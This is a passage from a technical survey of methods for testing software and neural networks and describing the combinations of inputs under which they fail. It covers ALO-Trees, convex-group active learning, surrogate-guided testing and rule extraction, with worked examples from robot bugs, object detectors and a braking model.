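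Hutchison and colleagues also let their trees split on whether two fields are equal, which would solve the two-flag case in one step. But the problem returns with three flags if the model fails when an odd number of them are on and each is on half the time. Half of the scenes then fail for every setting of any two flags, so splitting on one or two of them does not help separate the failures.

### Combinations of perturbations on neural networks

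So far, this section has relied on arithmetic and results from coded software. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for learned models. It tested combinations of perturbations on five neural networks. Four worked on images (handwritten digits, small photographs, street scenes and traffic signs), and the fifth judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Each perturbation, such as blur or contrast, had a severity from 0 to 5, so it is a field with six values in the terms used here.

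For every combination of severities, Arif and colleagues measured the share of test examples that the network got right. They expect these shares to multiply if two perturbations act independently. A network that gets 90% right under one perturbation and 80% under another should get 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% right under both. They propose a chi-squared test that compares such predictions with measured results, and interpret a poor fit as dependence.

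As stated, the multiplication rule gives wrong predictions when the network already makes mistakes on unperturbed inputs. The street-scene network was right on 82.2% of unperturbed inputs. Two perturbations with no effect would leave accuracy at 82.2%, whether applied separately or together, but the rule would predict 67.6% for the pair. The test could then report an interaction that doesn't exist. Dividing each accuracy by the starting accuracy before multiplying would remove this error.

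Their main experiment doesn't assume independence. Three perturbations give 216 combinations, 125 of which have all three active. Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the combinations with at most two active perturbations, then used it to predict the rest and compared the predictions with a full set of measurements. More than 90% of the errors across the 216 combinations were within 10 percentage points, but that includes the combinations used for training. On the hardest group, where every perturbation had a severity of at least 3 and none of the combinations were used for training, the worst average error for any network was 10.9 points. They used some measured three-way results to choose the forest's settings, so the test was slightly easier than predicting three-way results from pairs alone.

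This suggests that pairs of perturbations carry most of the information about larger combinations, at least for these five networks. But Arif and colleagues found that the predictions were less reliable for digits and traffic signs, and became worse as the severity and number of perturbations grew. They warn that the method may misjudge a model whose three-way effects don't show up in pairs, as with the three flags above, and recommend measuring some three-way combinations when a tester suspects this.

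The scores are also averages over many examples. They show how much blur and contrast together lower accuracy, but not which photographs fail or whether each photograph's failing severities form a product set. Some severe combinations leave a picture that no person could identify. Measures of image quality only partly solve this problem, because Arif and colleagues found recognisable and unrecognisable pictures with the same quality score.

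### When to believe a reported interaction

Once a tester allows interactions, the number of possible explanations becomes enormous. In *BayesFLo* (2024), Ji and colleagues count 59,048 (3¹⁰ − 1) combinations of values from ten two-valued fields that might each cause a software failure. Since each combination either is a cause or isn't, there are 2^59,048 possible sets of causes. Many of these sets will fit any results a tester could collect, so a good fit is weak evidence for a particular interaction.

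In *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) study when data can show which variable changes the effect of another. Using recorded data rather than queries, they trained neural networks to predict one quantity from the recent values of others, in a form that shows these interactions. Their main finding is that whether the data can identify an interaction depends on how the inputs vary together. Suppose a driving log contains fog only when the headlights are on. If speed is more dangerous in those scenes, no amount of similar data can show whether the fog or the headlights are responsible.

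To detect this in advance, Kuskova and colleagues compute the effective rank of the inputs, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary:

r = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance along one principal direction of the data. For two fields with equal variance and correlation ρ, the formula gives 2/(1 + ρ²), which is 2 when the fields are uncorrelated, 1.1 when the correlation is 0.9, and 1 when they are perfectly correlated.

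Kuskova and colleagues tested the network on a simulated system whose true interactions they knew. The system contained two separate interactions, each with its own modifying variable, which changes another variable's effect. The network recovered the interactions in none of five runs with 1,000 time steps, four of five with 5,000, and all five with 25,000. Kuskova and colleagues then made the two modifying variables increasingly correlated. At correlations of 0.99 and 1, the network failed in all ten runs, even with 25,000 time steps.

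Varied inputs are necessary but not sufficient, so they also recommend training the network twice from different random starting points and comparing the results. On air-quality records from Beijing, temperature ranked as the main influence on how nitrogen dioxide affects ozone at all four monitoring sites, which matches textbook chemistry. On economic data from 265 countries and regions, the inputs were varied enough, but investment ranked first in one run and trade openness in the other. On stock-market volatility, where the markets mostly move together, two runs had the same top variable only 44% of the time.

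In each run of the stock-market networks, the top variable scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the runner-up, but the top variable could differ between runs. A large lead in a single run is therefore poor evidence that an interaction is real. Agreement between two runs is better evidence but not proof, because both can produce the same wrong answer, for example when the true interaction involves more variables than the network can represent.

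A tester with a simulator has an advantage over somebody with a log, because the tester can separate fog from the headlights by setting one without the other. The advantage disappears if the tester's queries change the fields together. A tester who raises speed and fog in step from (0, 0) to (100, 100) sees failures begin at about (71, 71), but can't tell from those runs whether speed, fog or their product is responsible.

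### Tests with a known interaction

One way to find out how a method copes with interactions is to build them into the test. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Scenario Coverage for Failure-Aware First-Hit Batch Inverse Design*, do this for methods that search for promising new materials. They trained models to predict a property of a material from 5 or 15 numerical fields, then added an artificial rule that made some designs fail. For their interaction rule, the risk of a design is

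sigmoid(0.70 · z₁z₂/√d + 0.20 · |z₃| + 0.10 · max(z₁ − z₂, 0)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The number of fields is d, and each z is a weighted sum of all the fields with random weights. A design fails if its risk is above a threshold, which Yang and colleagues set so that about 20%, 30% or 40% of designs fail. The largest term contains a product, so reversing the signs of both z₁ and z₂ leaves that term unchanged, as with the Husky rule.

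Their search method tests five designs per round. It picks three for their individual promise and two to cover other possibilities in case the model's predictions are wrong. Yang and colleagues compared it with a method that picked all five for individual promise. On the superconductor data with interaction failures, their method found a good working design earlier in 37 of 90 comparisons and later in 20. It also reduced the share of failed tests by 13.5 percentage points. On the second set of materials there was almost no difference: it was earlier in 15 comparisons and later in 13. They call these breakdowns by failure type descriptive because each has too few comparisons for a firm conclusion.

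They wanted to find one working design as early as possible, so they didn't try to describe the failure region. But because the rule is known exactly, a tester could use the same set-up to measure the precision and recall of a description, as in the speed and fog example. It would be a very hard test for product set learning, because every field contributes to every weighted sum, so there is no small group of relevant fields to find, and the boundary cuts diagonally across all of them.

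## Describing failures that depend on combinations of fields

When failures depend on speed times fog, separate lists of failing speeds and failing fog values describe them poorly. Engineers who monitor industrial equipment have the same problem, often with hundreds of sensors. According to *Analyzing high-dimensional thresholds for fault detection and diagnosis using active learning*, by He, the monitoring software usually treats each sensor separately and ignores correlations between the signals, which can cause many false alarms.

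A better description needs conditions that each involve several fields. Hutchison and colleagues allow conditions that compare or combine two fields. Researchers in database search group the interacting fields and learn a shape for each group.

### How ALO-Trees chooses its tests

In 2024, Hutchison and colleagues proposed ALO-Trees (Active Learning Omnivariate Decision Trees) to replace HPSL's search for failing values. The method keeps HPSL's halving search for the relevant fields. It then runs a first batch of tests on those fields, fits a decision tree to the answers, uses the tree to choose further tests, and refits the tree.

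The first batch of tests is a Latin hypercube, which spreads a few tests evenly over each field. For ten tests, the method divides each field's range into ten bins and uses each bin once. Ten purely random tests would have a 35% chance of missing the top tenth of the fog range. One bin per field holds infinities and "not a number".

The other bins are equally wide on a compressed, roughly logarithmic scale, so most tests get small values. Hutchison and colleagues chose this scale because robot messages contain floating-point numbers of every size, and in their experience it matches where faults occur. The scale would suit the braking model badly, because with log(1 + x), half of the tests would have fog below 9 and only 11% would have fog of at least 60. A tester whose fields have a natural range should probably not compress the scale.

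To choose the next test, the method looks for an input where the tree's prediction is most doubtful. The tree's own confidence is a poor guide, because a tree can be very confident about a part of the space where nobody has run a test. ALO-Trees uses distances to tested inputs instead. Suppose the tree predicts "fails" for an untested input. Let d be the distance to the nearest test that failed and d′ the distance to the nearest test that passed (the other way round if the prediction is "passes"). The estimated chance P that the prediction is right is

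support = (1 + 1/d) / 2

boundary = d′ / (d + d′)

P = √(support × boundary)

The support score falls towards ½ as the nearest agreeing test gets further away. The boundary score is ½ when the nearest agreeing and disagreeing tests are equally far away, and close to 1 when the agreeing one is much nearer. The method runs the input with the highest entropy H(P), which is the one whose P is closest to ½.

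| Position of the untested input | d | d′ | P | H(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to an agreeing test | 1 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Midway between opposite answers | 4 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Far from every test | 10 | 40 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The second and third rows show that the formula favours both the boundary and unexplored regions. However, the support score exceeds 1 whenever d is below 1, which can push P above 1, an impossible value for a probability. For an input 0.1 away from both a passing and a failing test, P is 1.66. Capping the support score at 1 would fix this.

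If nearly all the early tests pass, the tree has too few failures to learn from. The method then samples around a known failure, within half the distance to the nearest passing test. If the new tests also pass, the nearest passing test is now closer to the failure, so the next round samples a smaller region.

Special values need separate treatment because "not a number" has no defined distance to any value. The method groups inputs by which fields hold which special values, and compares distances only within each group. Ten floating-point fields give 4¹⁰ groups, or more than a million. To choose which groups to test, the method uses a bandit algorithm, which shifts effort towards options that have produced good results.

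A tester with several simulators can also run a batch of tests in parallel. After choosing each test in the batch, the method temporarily assumes that the tree's prediction for it is correct. This lowers the uncertainty nearby, so the method tends to choose the next test elsewhere. Once the tests have run, their results replace the assumed ones. The method takes more computation than a dictionary search, which Hutchison and colleagues accept because running a robot test takes much longer than choosing one.

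### Conditions on two fields

An ordinary decision tree splits its data on one field at a time. ALO-Trees has ten kinds of split, in which x and y are any two fields and the method fits the constants p and q:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| x is infinite; x is "not a number" | the speed reading is "not a number" |
| x < p; x = p | fog below 60; mode equal to 2 |
| x = y; x and y have the same whole-number part | both camera flags have the same setting |
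| x + q·y < p; x + q·y = p | fog below sun height (q = −1, p = 0) |
| x·y < p; x·y = p | speed times fog below 5,000 |

Hutchison and colleagues based these forms on faults they saw while testing more than 20 robot systems over nearly a decade. The list doesn't need "and" or "or" because the branches of the tree express them.

Finding the best two-field split exactly is computationally hard in general, so the method fits the constants to estimated boundary points. It selects the tests that are closest to a test with the opposite result and takes the midpoint of each such pair. In the speed-times-fog example, a scene with speed 80 fails at fog 65 and passes at fog 60, so the estimated boundary point is (80, 62.5). Two more pairs might give (60, 83) and (92.5, 55). Multiplying speed by fog at the three points gives 5,000, 4,980 and 5,088, so the constant is probably near 5,000.

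Some boundary points may belong to a different condition, such as a limit on road wetness. The fitting procedure, RANSAC, therefore tries many candidate constants and keeps those that agree with the most points. It discards the remaining points, and a later split can handle the other condition. The tree then uses the fitted split with the greatest information gain. With 64 fields, most of the two-field forms would each require trying 2,016 pairs, so it helps to find the relevant fields first.

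The equality splits use a tolerance of the larger of 0.5 and 1% of p. That works for the whole numbers and large values in robot messages. But testers of neural networks often scale fields to run from 0 to 1, where two random values would count as equal three times out of four.

A tree grown this way can contain more than a reader needs, so the method prunes it in two steps. A standard procedure first removes the least useful branches one after another, producing a series of increasingly simple trees. The method then keeps the simplest tree whose performance is within one standard deviation of the best.

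The other step removes splits that later ones have made redundant. For example, the original braking model fails when fog is at least 60 and sun is at most 20. With few tests, fitting might produce the slanted split "fog minus twice the sun is at least 20". This gains about 0.24 bits, more than the 0.21 from "sun at most 20", so the tree would use it at the top. Once the correct limits on fog and sun are added below it, the slanted split no longer excludes anything that they don't, because every scene within those limits satisfies it. Ordinary pruning works from the bottom and would leave it there. This step works from the top, tries replacing each split with one of the splits directly below it, and keeps the change if the resulting tree is better for its size.

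### Results on robot bugs

Hutchison and colleagues compared ALO-Trees with HPSL on seven bugs from three systems. Three bugs came from the confidential cargo vehicle described earlier, three from ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, and one from the Husky rover. For two bugs, the team couldn't tell whether a symbol in the code was a variable or a constant, so they tested several versions, bringing the total to ten cases. They used the Python re-creations of the bugs mentioned earlier and did not run a robot or simulator during the comparison.

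Each method ran 120 times on each case. The team scored every description on 1,000 new random inputs, of which at least 10% failed and at least 10% passed. The score was balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on failing and passing inputs. A description that predicts "passes" for everything scores 50%. Balanced accuracy can be high despite poor precision when failures are rare. A description of the braking model that caught every failure but wrongly included a tenth of the passing scenes would score 95%, although fewer than half of the scenes it described would fail.

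ALO-Trees scored higher than HPSL in all but two cases and ran 35–50% fewer tests. These percentages exclude the search for relevant fields, which both methods share. In the braking example, that search took 14 queries and the dictionary search took 20, so halving the dictionary search would reduce the total by only 29%.

One exception was bug 27, the sine-and-cosine fault described earlier. Its passing inputs form the circle x² + y² = 1, and none of the ten splits includes a squared term. A tree could surround the circle with many straight splits, but placing them would require passing tests, which random testing would almost never produce. A tester who suspected the relationship could add x² + y² as a field, and one equality split with a tighter tolerance would then describe the bug.

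The other was bug 104, with conditions on nine fields. HPSL did better here, probably because it starts from a failing seed in which all the conditions already hold and changes one field at a time, while ALO-Trees changes many together. Four of the nine fields are true-or-false and must have particular values, so only one random setting in 16 gets even those four right. Hutchison and colleagues argue that faults with so many relevant fields are rare in robot software.

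The eight remaining cases are a favourable test, since they come from only five bugs and all of them are conditions that somebody wrote in code. For ArduPilot, the team defined the failure region as the inputs for which the conditions before and after a bug fix give different results. However, the team picked the three ArduPilot bugs at random from the ten suitable ones in a public collection, so it didn't choose them to fit the splits.

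For one ArduPilot bug, the finished tree checks whether the mode is 2, whether a roll setting is below 4,500.00007, and whether the maximum angle is below that roll setting. A list of values couldn't express the last condition. The tree closely resembles the programmers' fix. Hutchison and colleagues believe such a tree would lead a person to the right part of the code, but they didn't test this with a user study.

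### Convex regions within groups of fields

A tester may know which fields interact without knowing the formula. *Optimization for Active Learning-based Interactive Database Exploration* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for this situation, built for searching large databases such as a survey of the sky. A person marks individual records as interesting or not, and the system learns from these answers to find all the interesting records. For a tester, the interesting records would be the inputs on which the model fails.

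The method assumes that within each group of fields, the interesting region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The method also works if the uninteresting region is convex instead. A record is interesting only if its values lie in the interesting region of every group. If every group contains a single field, the interesting records form a product set of unbroken ranges.

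The speed-times-fog region is convex, so a tester who assumes convexity can correctly infer some results without further queries. Suppose scenes with (speed, fog) at (100, 55) and (55, 100) fail. Then every point on the line between them must also fail, including (77.5, 77.5). Now suppose (60, 60) passes. Then (40, 40) must pass too, because if it failed, every point on the line from it to (77.5, 77.5) would fail, including (60, 60).

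A few well-placed failures can therefore determine most of the failing region. The scenes (100, 100), (100, 51), (51, 100) and (71, 71) all fail, and the four-sided shape with these corners covers 93% of the failing area without including any passing scene. Repeated halving from (100, 100) finds the other three corners in about two dozen queries. The best product set that also includes no passing scene covers 56%.

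Grouping fields makes it possible to infer a larger failure region from the same known failures. Suppose speed and fog form one group and sun height another. Three failing scenes have the same sun height, and their speed and fog values form a triangle. A fourth failing scene has a different sun height, but its speed and fog values lie inside the triangle. Without groups, convexity guarantees failure only inside the pyramid with these four corners. Grouping extends the guarantee to any speed and fog in the triangle at any sun height between the two, which gives a prism with three times the pyramid's volume.

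Inputs that the known answers don't settle go to an ordinary classifier, and the system takes many of its next questions from among them. The count of such inputs also limits how wrong the result can be. Huang and colleagues measure accuracy by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and prove that

F1 ≥ N₊ / (N₊ + Nᵤ),

where N₊ is the number of records in a large sample that must be interesting and Nᵤ the number still unsettled. With 900 certain and 100 unsettled, F1 is at least 90% even if the classifier gets all 100 wrong. The bound takes no additional answers to calculate, which would be very useful to a tester with a small query budget. But it is valid only if the groups and the convexity assumption are right.

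The system checks those assumptions as it runs. It counts a conflict when a record should be interesting if the convexity assumption holds but gets the answer "not interesting". After too many conflicts in a group, the system stops assuming convexity there and relies on the classifier.

The groups come from experts or from earlier searches. To build them from earlier searches, the system starts with each field in its own group and merges two groups whenever a search used fields from both in one condition. A tester has no record of earlier searches, but could use the exchange test to form groups. If swapping one field between two failing scenes gives a passing scene, that field may belong in a group with another field that differs between them.

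Testing a model this way is also difficult because a simulator can't identify which groups of fields were to blame for a failure, as a person is asked to do when rejecting a record. The tester would have to copy one group at a time from the passing scene into a failing seed, which would take up to one more query per group.

### What grouping achieved in databases

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the sky survey, using astronomers' real queries as the correct answers. To reach an F1 of 95%, the method needed up to 100 labelled records for patterns in two fields and 160 to 240 for patterns in four to six. On a six-field pattern for which the method needed 240 records, an ordinary active learner hadn't reached an F1 of 40% after 500. Most of the advantage came from the groups. Without them, the method did no better than the ordinary learner on a four-field pattern, because almost everything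 remained unsettled. When the team added four or nine irrelevant fields to a two-field pattern, F1 was zero until the system included a step for selecting fields.

In a second experiment, 18 people searched a database of 5,622 cars by writing queries. They wrote a median of 12 queries and looked through a median of 98 cars. The team then used each person's final query as the correct answer in a simulation, and the method reached an F1 of 99% after a median of ten labelled cars. The learned region had to be right only about cars in the database, so a rough boundary was good enough where no car lay near it. A tester who wants to know about every possible scene can't rely on such gaps.

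The assumptions suited these databases well. Of 116 conditions in the astronomers' queries, 107 described a convex region and three described the outside of a convex region. Forty of the 45 queries joined their conditions with "and". All 70 numerical conditions in the car searches were convex. People wrote all of these conditions, just as programmers wrote the conditions behind the robot bugs.

Two related systems make weaker or stronger assumptions. *Uncertainty Sampling and Optimization for Interactive Database Exploration*, by Peng, Huang and colleagues, describes an earlier system from the same group that assumed a single convex region over all the fields, so a pattern in several pieces needed a separate search for each. Peng and colleagues rejected ordinary decision trees because such trees can't handle curved patterns. ALO-Trees partly removes this weakness with its product splits.

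The later method, from Di Palma, Diao and Liu's *A Factorized Version Space Algorithm for "Human-In-the-Loop" Data Exploration*, keeps the groups but drops the convexity assumption. The groups can share fields, and the user can specify any rule for combining their answers, including "or". For each group, the system samples many classifiers that fit the answers so far, then asks about the record that divides those classifiers most evenly across the groups. On one sky survey pattern with at most six fields, it reached an F1 above 90% after 100 labels, while the method of Huang and colleagues was at about 40%. But the user has to give a separate answer for each group on every record the system asks about.

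### Choosing between them

| Method | What it assumes | What a reader sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product set | Fields don't interact | A list or range for each field | Wrong description if they do |
| ALO-Trees | Boundaries follow ten simple forms | A short tree of conditions | More computation per test |
| Convex groups | Known groups, one convex region in each | A plot, if the groups are small | An answer for each group when an input passes |
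| Groups of any shape | Known groups and a known way to combine them | Classifiers, with no readable rule | An answer for each group on every input |

ALO-Trees' descriptions are clearly the easiest to read. "Speed times fog above 5,000" is shorter than a list of corners and suggests a cause. Huang and colleagues can plot the learned region and fit a formula to it, but the user has to propose the formula, and a group of five fields has no simple plot to base it on.

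The convex method is safer when nobody can guess the formula, because it can fit any curve that bulges outwards. But it handles only one region per group, whereas a tree can put separate regions on separate branches.

### Would a neural network fail in these shapes?

Hutchison and colleagues say they gave up generality to get shorter descriptions of faults in code. That is sensible for a robot's hand-written software, but a neural network contains no hand-written conditions, so its failures needn't match any of the ten forms.

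In a common type of network, where each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum, the boundary between two answers consists of flat pieces. Each piece usually depends on many or all of the fields, while a split in ALO-Trees can combine only two. Suppose a model fails when the sum of ten equally important, normally distributed fields is above average. The best condition on the sum of two of them would be right 65% of the time, versus 50% for a coin toss. Adding more splits could help, but the rule would no longer be short and readable. Convexity is a looser assumption, but training a network doesn't guarantee it either.

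The shape of a failure region also depends on the world the model acts in, which is one reason for optimism. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 metres per second, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that is 64 metres. If fog hides an obstacle until it is 50 metres away, the car will hit it whatever the model does. With v² as a computed field, ALO-Trees could describe all such collisions with one split on two fields.

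The tester learns the least about the model from these collisions, because retraining could not prevent them. The tester mostly wants to describe the scenes in which a better model would have stopped, and the shape of the region they form depends on what the tested model learned. Neither Hutchison and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tried their method on the failures of a learned model, so it is still unknown how often such regions have a simple form.

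## Using a surrogate model to choose tests and extract rules

With product sets, condition trees or convex groups, the tester has to assume a shape for the failure region before the first query. A surrogate model requires a weaker assumption, roughly that similar inputs give similar results. The tester trains the surrogate on the results so far, uses its fast predictions to decide what to run next, and looks for readable rules only at the end. This helps most when each test takes minutes to run.

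### The loop

The method starts like a surrogate-guided search for a first failure. The tester fits a surrogate, often a Gaussian process or a random forest, to a batch of random runs, then repeatedly picks the input that looks most useful, runs it on the real system, and refits the surrogate. When the testing budget runs out, a rule learner turns the labelled inputs into if–then rules.

The most useful input to test depends on the goal. The braking model will almost certainly fail on a scene with fog at 95 and sun at 5, so that scene is a good choice for collecting failures. It doesn't help locate the fog limit, but a scene with fog at 61 does, because there the surrogate predicts a 50% chance of failure.

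Recent work on testing learned agents mostly searches for likely failures. INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, tests agents trained by reinforcement learning. It fits a surrogate to logged runs, then searches for the environment settings with the highest predicted chance of failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds the goal of choosing settings that differ from each other. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a world model as the surrogate, predicting both the agent's next action and the environment's response, so it can play out a whole run without the simulator. The thesis *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* proposes SAMOTA, an older, related method for testing driving systems that contain neural networks.

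A rule learner does poorly with a collection of likely failures, though. If nearly every low-sun scene in the data has fog above 70, the rules "fog at least 60" and "fog at least 30" fit equally well. The learner also needs passing scenes with fog just below the level where failures begin.

### Predicted answers or boundary tests

*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of producing data for extracting rules. Each test gets a score that is positive for a pass, negative for a failure, and further from zero when the result is clearer.

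The surrogate-assisted method saves runs by accepting some predictions in place of real results. It generates a random input, predicts the score, and accepts the prediction if it is further from zero than the surrogate's typical error. Otherwise, it runs the scene and retrains the surrogate on the result. Suppose the score is the distance in metres between the stopped car and the obstacle, and the typical error is 2. If the predicted score is 8, the true score is plausibly between 6 and 10, so the method records a pass without running the scene. It does run the scene for a predicted score of −1, because the true score could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 1. Most real runs therefore test inputs near the boundary between passing and failing. The method trains seven kinds of surrogate and always uses the one with the lowest current error.

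The alternative is to choose tests near the estimated boundary and run all of them. One version fits a regression tree, finds the thresholds that separate passing from failing tests, and samples each field within 5% of its threshold. Another fits a logistic regression, generates random inputs, and picks the one closest to the regression's decision boundary.

If the braking model's thresholds were 60 for fog and 20 for sun, the tree version would draw fog values from 57 to 63 and sun values from 19 to 21 in the same test. All the tests would fall near the corner where the two thresholds meet, and none would show whether the fog threshold is still 60 when the sun is at 5.

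All the methods spent half their budget on the same kind of starting data, including extra tests between known failures if failures were scarce. A standard rule learner then produced the rules. Jodat and colleagues tested six systems with 16 requirements between them, and scored the rules on new random inputs:

| How the tests were chosen | Precision | Recall | More accurate than random |
|---|---|---|---|
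| Surrogate-assisted | 72% | 88% | 14 of 16 requirements |
| Boundary, regression tree | 64% | 85% | 9 of 16 |
| Boundary, logistic regression | 62% | 87% | 7 of 16 |
| Random, spread out | 57% | 83% | – |

The surrogate-assisted rules classified 83% of inputs correctly on average. They improved on random testing mainly in precision, but more than a quarter of the inputs they describe would still pass. On the four requirements where runs were slow, the method also slightly outperformed an adaptation of Alhazen, an existing tool that refines a decision tree by testing along each of its branches. The surrogate-assisted method had 76% precision and 85% recall, compared with 73% and 83% for the Alhazen adaptation.

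A companion thesis, *Machine-Learning-Assisted Test Generation to Characterize Failures for Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports 90% accuracy for decision trees and 83% for rules. Jodat and colleagues still prefer rules because they are shorter. Trees built with Alhazen's settings contained 40% more rules.

All six systems were coded. Five were control models from Lockheed Martin, including an autopilot, and the sixth was a program that allocates network bandwidth. A run took about half a minute for the autopilot and about four and a half minutes for the network program.

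On the 12 requirements that were quick to test, Jodat and colleagues also ran the inputs that the surrogate had labelled, and only 1.43% of the labels in the data were wrong. But the errors probably cluster near the boundary, where they do the most harm because they influence the limits in the rules. The "typical error" is a mean absolute error, and if errors follow a normal distribution, a prediction that only just clears this margin has the wrong sign about one time in five.

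### Failures that invalid tests cause

Jodat and colleagues wanted rules mainly to recognise test failures that don't indicate a fault in the system. An autopilot can't climb if the pilot points the nose down and leaves the throttle closed, so such a test fails however good the autopilot is. Nobody had listed all such conditions in advance. A rule learner can propose them, and a person can check them against what is known about the system.

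The team kept only rules whose matching tests all failed, and dropped any rule that another one implied. That left 56 rules for the autopilot and seven for the network. According to the aircraft's handbook, 47 of the 56 described misuse, such as the nose at −28 or lower and the throttle at 0.1 or lower for the first 300 seconds. The other nine may describe real faults or misuse that the handbook doesn't cover, so an engineer should look at them first.

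For the network, an expert with more than 25 years' experience approved all seven rules. Six matched limits he already knew. The seventh was that quality fails when three of the eight traffic classes together use more than 75% of their combined maximum. He hadn't been able to estimate this limit, and a resulting inspection of the source code showed that those three classes have priority over the rest.

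The seventh rule limits a sum, so a product set couldn't express it. The rule learner found it only because the team supplied sums as computed fields. They tried the individual classes and all 247 sums of two or more classes, and kept the two sets of fields that gave the most accurate rules.

None of the 47 autopilot rules, and only two of the seven network rules, could be learned from the starting data alone. Jodat and colleagues credit the surrogate for the rest, but collecting the starting data used only half of the budget, so some of the gain must come from the additional real runs.

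The same procedure would be useful for the braking model. Its rules would probably identify unavoidable collisions early, such as those where fog hides the obstacle until the car is too close to stop. The tester could then exclude such scenes and use the remaining runs to look for collisions that a better model would avoid.

Jodat's later thesis, *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (2026), extends rule learning to simulators that produce inconsistent results. The case studies include Dave2, a neural network that steers a car from camera images. Jodat reports that inconsistent results in the training data had little effect on the rules. The thesis is more recent than most evidence for rules about a learned model, but its main claims cover coded and learned systems together.

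### An object detector and scenes written as programs

The study closest to this report's problem is older. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) looked for readable conditions under which a trained network fails to detect cars. They explicitly searched for a product set in which failure was as likely as possible.

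They wrote each type of scene as a short program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. One program places a car on a traffic island, 5 to 20 metres ahead of the camera and turned by up to 90 degrees, at a time between 6:00 and 18:00. The game Grand Theft Auto V then renders the scene. Each scene's fields include weather, time, car model, colour and position, and the team added computed fields such as distance.

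The failure test compared the detector's boxes with the true positions of the cars and counted an image as incorrect if the F1 score was 0.8 or less. This threshold is strict for a scene with one car, where one extra box lowers F1 to 0.67, but lenient for a scene with four cars, where a detector that misses one still scores 0.86.

For each of four scene types, Kim and colleagues labelled 950 random images and extracted rules with two methods, an ordinary decision tree and anchors. The anchors method starts from one input and looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same. It needs a great many queries, and rendering an image for each would have been too slow, so the team trained a random forest to predict from the fields whether the detector would succeed, and ran the anchor search on the forest.

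They also tried both methods with extra information about which units in the network were active, which gave four sets of rules per scene type. The best results were:

| Scene type | Incorrect images, all → inside failure rule | Correct images, all → inside success rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | 34.7% → 87.2% | 65.3% → 89.4% |
| One car partly hidden by another | 27.7% → 44.9% | 72.3% → 82.3% |
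| Three cars merging, sun in front | 38.3% → 83.4% | 61.7% → 79.4% |
| Car cutting in, another over the centre line | 10.4% → 57.3% | 89.6% → 96.2% |

On the traffic island, failures were common when the other car was a Pranger (a car model in the game), was within 8.84 metres and was to one side of a certain line. The matching rule for success amounted to the car being more than about 11 metres away. Surprisingly, the detector did worse with nearby cars, which a list of failing images might not have made obvious.

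The weakest result, for scenes with a partly hidden car, was probably due to a missing field in the game's data. The game sometimes added unrequested pedestrians to these scenes, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The data didn't include these pedestrians, so no rule could refer to them.

Adding information about the network's internal activity improved most of the success rules but generally made the failure rules worse. With three merging cars, it reduced the failure rate among images matching the anchor rule from 83.4% to 36.5%, slightly below the rate for all images. Kim and colleagues think the failure rules got worse because activity patterns linked to failure were rare in the data.

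The detector had learned from 10,000 images made with the same game, and the camera had a fixed position in each scene type. The results therefore show that a learned model can have failures that can be described in a narrow setting. They are not evidence about real streets or about detectors built since 2019.

### When the rules describe the surrogate

A rule learner trained on a surrogate's predictions can produce rules that fit the surrogate perfectly but fit the model badly. Suppose a tester has run the braking model on no low-sun scenes with fog between 50 and 60, and the surrogate predicts that failures begin at 50. The learner then produces the rule "fog at least 50 and sun at most 20". Only 41 of the 51 fog values in this rule lead to a collision, so its precision is 80%, but comparing the rule with the surrogate would not reveal this.

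The remedy is to generate new scenes that satisfy the rule and run them on the real model. If the tester runs 20, about four will pass, and there is only a 1% chance that none will. All the passing scenes will have fog in the fifties, which shows the tester which limit to move. Adding them to the data also corrects the surrogate. The other 62 fields should vary as they do in the scenes the tester cares about, since a rule may hold only near the scenes it came from. (How many runs justify how much confidence is a question for a later section.)

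These extra runs are practical because there are few rules. Twenty runs for each of the seven network rules would take ten and a half hours. The check would be worthwhile because Jodat and colleagues kept rules whose matching tests all failed, but the surrogate may have predicted some of those failures. They measured accuracy on random inputs from the whole space, few of which would fall inside any one narrow rule.

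Kim and colleagues had to run this check because hardly any of their 950 held-out scenes matched the failure rules. They put each rule back into its Scenic program, generated 500 new images and ran the detector on them. The failure rates in the table come from these images. Choosing the best of four rules on the same images makes the result look slightly better than it is, but with 500 images the standard error is only about two percentage points, far smaller than the improvements.

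Their rule for the car cutting in shows how much a rule can depend on the surrogate. It requires three particular car models and limits three colour values. If the program draws models and colours uniformly, as Scenic does by default here, only about one scene in 180,000 satisfies the rule. The 950 training scenes would almost certainly include just one match, the scene from which the anchor search started. The rest of the support for the rule came from the random forest. Only the new images gave good reason to trust the forest. They showed that it was partly right, since 57.3% of them failed, compared with 10.4% normally.

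Running the model on scenes that satisfy a rule measures the rule's precision but not its recall. The traffic-island rule accepts only Prangers, one of 14 car models, so it can describe at most 7% of scenes if all models are equally likely. The detector fails on 87.2% of the scenes that satisfy the rule and 34.7% of all scenes, so the rule reliably produces failures but covers at most 18% of them. Kim and colleagues report that the rule covers 69% of the feature space, but this can't mean 69% of scenes, because then at least 60% of all scenes would fail instead of 34.7%.

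### Querying the model during the rule search

The tester can also query the real model while building the rules, which removes the surrogate altogether. Active Decision Set Induction, the method that Lu and Ester used on a neural network trained on census records, works this way. It starts with no rules and repeatedly makes one small edit, such as adding a rule or changing a condition. Each edit should increase

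Q = accuracy − 0.01 × number of rules,

where accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules agree with the network. An extra rule must therefore improve accuracy by more than one percentage point.

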